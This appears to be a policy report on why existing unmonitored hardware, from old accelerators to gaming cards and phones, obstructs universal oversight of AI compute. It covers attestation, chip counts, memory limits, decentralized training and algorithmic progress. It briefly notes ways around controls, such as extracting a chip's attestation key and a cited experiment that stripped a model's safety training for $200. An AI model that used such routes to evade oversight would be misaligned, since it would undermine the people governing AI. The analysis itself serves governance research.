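# Existing unmonitored computers as an obstacle to universal compute oversight

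## Why computers already in use matter for compute oversight

Compute oversight means supervising artificial intelligence through the computers it runs on. A government, or several governments under a treaty, tracks the relevant chips, finds out how their owners use them and, in stricter versions, limits what the chips can do. Most proposals concern future chips, but people and companies already own billions of phones, PCs, graphics cards and servers, known as the installed base. Almost none of these devices has a feature that would let an outsider check what it is computing. Depending on the goal of the oversight, the installed base could be a minor obstacle or make that goal unachievable.

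### Why chips are a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Compute, however, comes from chips, which are physical objects. Someone has to manufacture each one, a seller can refuse to sell it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

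*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing compute on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning whoever controls the hardware can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms can make the hardware. At the time, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

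Data-centre AI chips made up an estimated one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. People usually cite this figure as an argument for control, since rules can cover AI while leaving nearly all other computing alone. It also gives some idea of how much hardware such rules leave out. Most of the other chips are simple ones in cars and appliances that will never run a language model, but they also include the processors in phones and gaming PCs.

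Governments already regulate AI through compute. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American reporting rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when the next administration withdrew it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

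### Training a model and running it

Those thresholds are given in FLOP, a measure of the amount of calculation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts often express speed in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A graphics card a quarter as fast counts as 0.25 H100-equivalents.

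Training a model means running a program that works through a vast body of data and adjusts the model's numerical parameters as it goes. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves 30% of its peak speed in practice. At that rate, about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each second, one H100 would need more than a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold, while ten thousand would need 39 days. Training on this scale is done in data centres, which is why regulators applying a training threshold focus on them.

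Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes fairly little compute when a single copy answers a single user. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs enormous compute for it, and Sastry and colleagues think that most AI compute goes to inference. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, users get the result of the training without paying for it. Sastry and colleagues find the comparison between AI chips and uranium encouraging, but they concede that it fails here. Knowing a bomb's design has often not been enough to build one, whereas downloaded parameters let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

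Changing a downloaded model is also cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The model then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Ansari adds that the boundary between training and inference is becoming less clear, because a model can also gain ability from extra computation when it answers. Training thresholds do not count that computation.

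### What a monitored chip would contain

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term hardware-enabled mechanism for a function embedded in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, such as reporting how much a chip has computed or stopping it from working without a licence. Sometimes such a function could be added without new chips by changing the firmware, the low-level code stored on a device that controls how its hardware operates.

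Much of the scheme relies on attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed statement of what it is or what software it runs. The device generates a private key, which stays in a security module on the chip, and a public key, which the verifier receives in advance. The device then measures something about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded or how many clock cycles it has run, and signs the result with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the result came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. Attestation fails if the owner extracts the private key from the chip, because another machine can then impersonate the device.

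Recent data-centre chips have some of these parts. The H100 holds keys that Nvidia fuses in at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and a determined owner with a laboratory is much harder to defend against than another customer on the same server. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that mechanisms for enforcing limits, as opposed to reporting, are still largely policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. Nearly all working computers are currently unmonitored, meaning that no mechanism, register or inspection covers them.

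### Two aims of oversight

Compute oversight could cover only the places where companies and states build and serve the most capable AI, perhaps a few thousand large data centres. Universal compute oversight is far more ambitious. It would be able to monitor or limit AI work on practically every machine that could run something dangerous, including home PCs.

Computers already in use are only a minor gap in data-centre oversight. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why by distinguishing two effects of better algorithms. The "access effect" lets more people afford a model of a given ability, while the "performance effect" gives anyone with a fixed budget a better model than before. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to stay ahead and to reach new dangerous capabilities first. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern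 Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) conclude that as long as larger training runs keep bringing benefits, the most capable models will probably come from a small number of actors whom compute rules can reach. If the worst risks lie with those models, a small stock of old graphics cards is not a serious threat.

High-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times more theoretical performance for the money, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper estimates that someone who stockpiled them could develop significant AI capabilities but would fall short of the frontier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that intelligence agencies and inspectors would likely notice a state or major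 company stockpiling at scale, and that this becomes more obvious as the buyer's share of the cards grows. It concludes that a treaty could likely exempt consumer GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar exemption for gaming cards.

Old data-centre chips are a bigger gap in oversight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without attestation will stay in service through a long transition, during which a significant fraction of the world's compute will be outside any hardware regime. It argues that governance need only cover new chips, because the ungoverned fraction will then decline by itself. This is reasonable for data centres, partly because inspectors can enter them. Ansari classes physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable today, and both work with chips of any age.

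Universal oversight has to cover every machine that can run a dangerous model, so it can fail even as the share of ungoverned compute falls. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes capabilities spreading quickly from large systems to compact models that run on consumer devices, helped by techniques such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes exempting consumer GPUs, but says that malicious actors could keep getting small amounts of AI-relevant compute through them and that recalling the existing stock would likely be impractical. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments control only AI chips, but acknowledge that many capabilities, including risky ones, will then become increasingly achievable on "ungovernable" compute.

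Many people would not want universal oversight even if it were possible. Sastry and colleagues and Heim and colleagues both recommend excluding small-scale computing because of how supervising it would affect privacy and the balance of power between citizens and the state. The Clipper chip, whose history O'Gara and colleagues recount, is a loose precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages, but concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely used. Mueller, whose objection Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature, doubts that universal oversight is possible at all. He argues that the computing behind AI is no different from other networked computing, so anyone who wanted to govern AI as a general capability would have to control all of it.

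According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on hardware spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. If it can, scattered unmonitored machines become a problem for data-centre oversight as well as for universal oversight.

### The argument in four premises

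The case that existing computers are the central obstacle to universal oversight runs as follows:

1. Better algorithms lower the amount of compute that a dangerous capability needs.
2. Machines already sold lack oversight features.
3. Those machines last for years.
4. One misused machine may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

So rules that apply only to new chips may arrive too late.

Hardly anyone disputes that better algorithms reduce the compute a given task needs, but people disagree about how fast this is happening and whether it holds for the capabilities that matter. "How better software changes what an old machine can do" covers that disagreement. The claim about missing features needs qualifying, because an H100 has some of what oversight requires and a firmware update might put it to use. "Adding oversight to machines already sold" examines how far such updates could go. "How fast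 old computers leave use" tests the claim about lifetimes. The average lifetime matters less than it may seem, because a universal regime has to wait for the machines that last longest.

The assumption that one machine may be enough to cause serious harm is disputed. It is supported by the fact that the harm from a model need not be proportional to the hardware behind it. Sastry and colleagues give the examples of a pathogen design that its author shares widely and a computer virus that spreads by itself. But *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that those with the most compute could use their better models to build defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. It also allows that some fields, including biotechnology, may greatly favour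 the attacker. Sastry and colleagues list the balance between offence and defence as an open research question. Data-centre oversight may be enough if defence generally wins, because leftover machines would then be an ordinary policing problem. However, a regime that covers 99% of capable machines can still fail if offence wins in even one field.

The conclusion also depends on timing. Suppose every new device carries a working mechanism starting *D* years from now, and the last capable unmonitored machines drop out of use *L* years after that. Rules that cover only new chips come too late if one of those machines can run something catastrophic before *D* + *L* years have passed. "Comparing the rates: can the gap close in time?" gives figures for this comparison.

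In May 2025, O'Gara and colleagues warned that manufacturers were producing chips without governance mechanisms in increasingly large quantities, and that the longer these mechanisms take to develop and introduce, the larger the pool of harder-to-govern chips will grow. They gave no yearly figure. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay written in early 2026, makes the same point about what it calls "legacy compute". O'Gara and colleagues conclude that designs requiring major chip changes are less promising, since they could take several years to reach production, and that anything that works on existing chips is especially valuable.

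Their warning concerns AI accelerators, the chips that firms build for data centres. The gaming cards they would exempt are a bigger problem for universal oversight, because *D* never arrives for them and every card sold adds to the unmonitored pool.

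## How many machines exist and what they can do

Nobody has counted all the computers that a universal regime would have to cover. The best figures are for AI accelerators, because only a few companies design them and outsiders can use financial reports to estimate how many they sell. Counts of gaming cards, PCs, consoles and phones are much rougher.

### AI accelerators

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published the most detailed estimates of AI chip sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using remarks in Nvidia's earnings statements, then divides each share by an estimated average price. The results can be partly checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper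 generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Evidence on the other chip designers is thinner, especially on Amazon, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Stanford's AI Index later gave 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had raised the estimate for the end of 2025 to about 20 million. Some of those chips had not yet been installed. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at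 the end of 2025. If they take six months, about 12 million were.

Combining two of these estimates gives a rough total of about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Sellers had shipped about 12 million by mid-2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the cumulative total then grew 2.6-fold in a year. The two inputs come from different versions of the database, so the result could easily be off by several million.

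Growth has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI first estimated that quarterly sales had multiplied by 3.3 a year from 2022 onwards, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer estimate, from October 2026, separates the boom that followed ChatGPT from later years and finds that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports a projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as when it was written in August 2026.

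These totals quantify the growing pool of hard-to-govern chips that O'Gara and colleagues warned about. Buyers added about 19 million H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026, more than all earlier sales together. If growth continues at roughly this rate, each year's delay in fitting new chips with a working mechanism more than doubles the amount of older compute that someone has to deal with.

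Accelerators are fairly easy to find. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But watching only the leading developers would miss a lot of compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

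In these totals, Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, counts sales of Nvidia's lower-grade L40 data-centre card as zero, and starts its Nvidia data in 2022. It covers only the main designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. These choices have little effect on an estimate of total compute, because recent sales far exceed older ones. They matter more for universal oversight, because even an old or obscure chip can run a model.

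### The other classes

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that manufacturers produced close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT's release, mostly for video games. If a GPU lasts three to six years, between 300 and 600 million are in use at any time. Those lifetimes are the low and middle assumptions in AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which calls them highly speculative.

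The table below covers each class of machine as of 2026. Only the accelerator count comes from a systematic estimate, and the counts for servers, PCs, consoles and phones are order-of-magnitude figures. Speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths are rounded from manufacturers' peak specifications for common models, so they overstate every device's performance in practice. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its memory.

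| Class | Number in use | Basis of the count | Speed of one device, in H100-equivalents | Usable memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | About 21 million sold from 2022 to late 2025 | Sum of Epoch AI's estimates; most are uncertain by about 1.5 times either way | 0.1–2.5 | 16–288 GB | 0.6–8 TB/s | Hundreds of Gbit/s |
| General servers | Tens of millions, perhaps 100 million | Order of magnitude | 0.005–0.2 | 64 GB–2 TB | 0.1–1 TB/s | 10–100 Gbit/s |
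| Gaming graphics cards | 300–600 million | Yearly production times assumed lifetime | 0.03–0.4 | 8–32 GB | 0.25–1.8 TB/s | Home internet, about 60 Mbit/s upload |
| PCs without such a card | More than 1 billion | Order of magnitude | 0.001–0.03 | 8–32 GB, shared with other programs | 0.05–0.15 TB/s | Home internet |
| Current Sony and Microsoft consoles | Over 100 million | Order of magnitude | 0.005–0.02 | 10–16 GB, shared with the system | 0.2–0.6 TB/s | Home internet |
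| Smartphones | Several billion | Order of magnitude | 0.001–0.02 | 4–16 GB, shared with other programs | 0.02–0.08 TB/s | Home or mobile internet |

The ranges have some exceptions. A few desktop computers share a large pool of memory between the processor and graphics chip, so they can hold models too large for any gaming card. Many older phones and PCs fall below their ranges.

AI Impacts, a research group, earlier estimated the combined computing power of gaming and data-centre GPUs. For each year, it multiplied market researchers' estimates of global GPU spending by the computing speed a dollar bought at the time and by the share of that year's GPUs likely to still be working. Adding up the years gave a best guess of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for early 2023, within a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, contributed less than 1%. The main weakness is the spending data,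 because the market reports were behind a paywall and it was unclear which chips they included. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the figure probably describes peak rather than typical speed.

That figure is hard to compare with today's accelerator totals because AI Impacts measured GPUs at 32-bit precision. Dividing it by the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s gives about 4 million H100-equivalents. Dividing by the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed, which is 50 to 67 trillion FLOP/s depending on the version, gives 60 to 80 million. The right number lies between these results, because many gaming cards also run faster at 16 bits but gain far less speed than the H100 does. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, but it suggests that gaming hardware once made up a large part of the world's capacity for AI work.

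### From a count of chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which AI companies now use widely. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H20, a weaker version that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules on China, performs 296 trillion, so each one counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents (296 ÷ 1,980). Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s up to late 2025, which equal roughly 224,000 H100-equivalents. Each Nvidia B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 937,000 of them equal about 2.4 million.

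Measured in H100-equivalents, the H20s are almost negligible. But an H20 has 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and reads it about a fifth faster, so it can hold a larger model and produce text for a single user at least as quickly. An oversight body that ranked chips by H100-equivalents would put the H20 near the bottom of its list, even though it is one of the more useful chips on the list for running a downloaded model.

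The choice of measure also explains much of the dispute over how far an H100 exceeds consumer hardware. The H100 has circuits specialised for the low-precision arithmetic of AI models. At 16 bits it is roughly four to nine times as fast as Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card, depending on the precision the card uses for running totals, and it has five times the memory. People who propose limits on AI chips sometimes say that an H100 is thousands of times faster than a consumer processor, which suggests that a limit expressed in H100s would never affect an ordinary household. This compares the H100 with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most programs, but most of a consumer laptop's computing power is in its graphics chip. Critics of the claim compare the H100 with the RTX 5080 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where both reach around 50 trillion FLOP/s, but this understates the H100 because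 it leaves out its advantage at low precision.

The critics are closer to the truth about gaming cards, since one H100 does the work of perhaps three to ten good cards, not thousands. The gap is much less certain for laptops. Informal estimates put an H100 at 3 to 300 times the performance of most laptops on AI tasks, and the field lacks careful measurements across many types of machine. This uncertainty affects how hard it would be for a government to set a limit, because restricting the best gaming cards would annoy some people, while restricting laptops would be close to impossible.

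### Memory decides which model fits

To run at full speed, a model's parameters have to fit in the memory attached to the processor. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB. Storing the parameters at 4 bits cuts these to 4 GB and 35 GB, with some loss of quality. The model also needs working space for the text it is processing. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 1,053 GB at 16 bits. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, but the model fits on eight H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory.

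Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the machine has to store not only the parameters but also the correction it will make to each one and a record of recent corrections. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is four times what the largest gaming card holds. Owners can reduce this by adjusting only a small part of a model, which is why changing a downloaded model takes so much less hardware than building one.

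Once a model fits in memory, memory bandwidth usually determines how fast it responds to one user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean. The maximum speed is therefore the bandwidth divided by the model's size. For an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that is about 840 tokens a second on an H100, 450 on the best gaming card, 110 on a PlayStation 5, 25 on an ordinary PC and 15 on a good phone. Real speeds are lower, but people read at perhaps 5 tokens a second, so even the phone could keep up.

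The H100 is far better than a gaming card at serving many users at once, because it can advance hundreds of conversations each time it reads the model's parameters. Its extra arithmetic speed is most useful for this kind of work, which is why companies that run AI services buy it. Someone misusing a model may need only one conversation or a few, and for that an H100 is about twice as good as the best gaming card, a much smaller gap than their peak speeds suggest. Peak speed is also a poor guide to output when comparing data-centre chips. According to Wing VC, the H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, yet it produces up to 1.9 times as much output on a 70-billion-parameter model.

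Li applies this reasoning to the whole stock of accelerators with a new index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is working through a long task. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that capacity measured this way grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The index accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, but when Epoch's researchers tested the index on a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. The 4.6-fold growth is therefore an estimate of potential capacity, but it suggests that H100-equivalents understate how fast the capacity to run AI is growing.

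### Why scattered machines do not add up

If a typical gaming card is worth 0.05 H100-equivalents, 300 to 600 million of them total 15 to 30 million H100-equivalents, close to the total for all data-centre accelerators sold by mid-2026. However, the gaming cards could not train a frontier model by ordinary methods, because home internet connections are far too slow for the data they would have to exchange.

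In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own batch of data and calculates a small correction to every parameter. The groups then combine their corrections and begin the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that chips update one another several times a second, over billions of updates. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that wants to train models this way over the internet, acknowledges that internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre.

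Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending a 32-bit correction for each parameter and receiving the combined result takes about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent transferring data.

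Engineers have greatly reduced the problem, partly by having participants exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each participant makes up to 500 updates alone before sharing the accumulated change, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. Participants can also send their corrections at lower precision, or send only the largest ones. A later version of DiLoCo combines some of these methods and sends data while the chips are still calculating, which cuts the bandwidth it needs about a hundredfold.

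Splitting a training run among eight participants instead of one is about as wasteful as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI estimates from a simple extrapolation that 10,000 participants would need six times as much calculation as a data centre to reach the same result. DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which takes 160 GB for a 10-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter. This favours participants with data-centre hardware, so a run "over the internet" need not involve anyone's home PC.

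Splitting the model itself among the participants gets around the memory limit. Each machine handles a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine, so people whose graphics cards have little memory can take part. Pluralis has used this approach to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a network of volunteers. It works better for large models than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the calculation they do in between, so they spend a smaller share of their time idle.

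Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, is even easier to spread across many machines. Most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 participating machines.

As of late 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest frontier models. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the same as 3,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak and 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. But the compute used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier training had grown about fivefold a year.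 If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up in five and a half years.

Epoch concludes that decentralized training projects are unlikely to match the frontier's scale this decade. It expects the main limit to be assembling enough machines rather than slow connections. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing effort so far, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Today's decentralized training networks might therefore grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

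Existing unmonitored computers could undermine training thresholds. A network the size of Folding@home could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without using a large data centre. Folding@home's peak computing power was equivalent to about 2,500 H100s running at 16-bit precision. That is a tiny fraction of the hardware in people's homes, so the main difficulty would be recruiting and coordinating participants, not finding enough machines. The network would be hard to keep secret if it relied on thousands of strangers, but a few dozen participants with good hardware would have a better chance.

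Large companies have reasons to train across several sites, mainly a shortage of power in any one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this from community training over the internet because the two raise different problems for governance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be a very large building with its own power supply and dedicated fibre links, so inspectors could find it as easily as any other data centre.

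### Which machines matter, and when

A single server full of accelerators of any age can already run large open-weight models and adapt them to new purposes. Gaming cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory and desktop computers with large shared memory can run medium-sized models at useful speeds.

General-purpose servers can also run large models, though people who write about compute governance seldom mention them. They are slow at arithmetic but often have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and many recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits it needs about 700 GB of memory but reads only 37 GB for each token. A server that reads 500 GB a second could therefore produce up to 13 tokens a second without an AI chip. Such a server would be far too slow for training and poorly suited to serving customers,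 but adequate for one user willing to wait.

Gaming cards with 8 to 12 GB of memory, ordinary PCs, current consoles and recent phones would become important if a model with a dangerous capability could fit in a few gigabytes. These devices already have enough bandwidth to run a model of that size, so their owners would gain more from smaller models of the same ability than from faster chips. Consoles are a partial exception because Sony and Microsoft allow only approved software on them, and an owner would first have to break that protection.

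Old phones and PCs matter only when someone pools them for work that divides into independent pieces, such as generating many attempts at a problem and keeping the best. The model must also be small enough to run on each device. These machines probably make up a large share of the billions of devices counted, but an oversight regime that could safely ignore them would still have to cover well over a billion machines.

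## How better software changes what an old machine can do

A graphics card's speed and memory are fixed, but the software it can run keeps improving. In June 2024, the best model in Epoch AI's data that fitted on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory was Google's Gemma 2 27B. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several widely used tests. In August 2025, the same card could run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 49. The best models of any size had scored about 30 in mid-2024, so in little more than a year, cards that people already owned could run a model that outscored all of them.

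### Training, shrinking and downloading

Better software can make an old machine more capable in three ways. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for training, so a machine that is too slow to train a given model today might be able to in a few years. Developers also learn to build equally capable models with fewer parameters, which machines with less memory can run. And an owner can download a model that someone else trained in a data centre.

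Training a model is by far the slowest way to get one on an old machine. A card with a third of an H100's speed, roughly that of Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP each second at 30% of its peak, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so the card would need nearly 7,000 years to repeat that run. But the same card can already run models that score higher than GPT-4 did. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB and downloads in 20 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

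Any machine with enough memory can use a new model on the day of its release, however old the machine is. Developers can put extra work into making a model small, for example through distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. People who download the small model don't need hardware that could run the large one.

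Downloading a model depends on somebody releasing its parameters or failing to protect them. If all releases stopped, owners of old machines could still use the models already in circulation and modify them with little compute. Further gains would then require training on whatever hardware people could use without permission.

### How far a gaming card lags behind

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It first calculated the largest model a card could hold, assuming 4-bit parameters at 0.54 bytes each, 6.6 GB of working memory for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for supporting software. The limit was about 27 billion parameters for Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the top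 scores over time for open-weight models below the limit, fitted another for frontier models, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

One-card models lagged frontier models by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which is not independent evidence because it includes both of those tests. On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the lag was 12.4 months, but one-card models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

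Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In an extreme example from its data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 61 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 to Claude's 77. Differences in how organisations ran the tests may explain some of that gap, but the science score alone doesn't show that phones had caught up with Claude.

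The study raises its size limit when the RTX 5090 appears, so it does not quite hold the hardware fixed. This matters little, because the best model for the older card in August 2025 scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best for the newer card scored 53, while OpenAI's o1 had reached 52 the previous December. Long answers are a bigger problem. Models that reason before they reply can average 20,000 tokens an answer, which raises the working memory needed to about 15 GB. By Epoch AI's formula, this would cut the newer card's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

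The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check for 2026. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 in Epoch AI's table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. That puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind, near the top of the earlier range. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151 and the version Alibaba hosts may differ from the downloadable one.

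Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But most of these models need more than one card. The largest Qwen 3.5 model in the table has 397 billion parameters, which take up more than 210 GB at 4 bits, or the memory of about seven RTX 5090s. An owner of one card therefore waits perhaps half a year longer for the same capability than someone with a small server.

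### How fast the compute requirement falls

People who want to train a model need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

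The usual estimate has been that algorithms for language models become three times as efficient each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 systems from 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar. It concludes that a regime meant to detect training to a given level of ability must monitor a large amount of compute from the start or keep expanding what it monitors. The owner of an old machine gets the full algorithmic improvement without the hardware improvement.

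Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single score of ability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the ability gained from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. With training compute held constant, better software would have raised ability by roughly 0.3 points a year. The frontier gained 0.55 points a year because companies were also spending more on compute.

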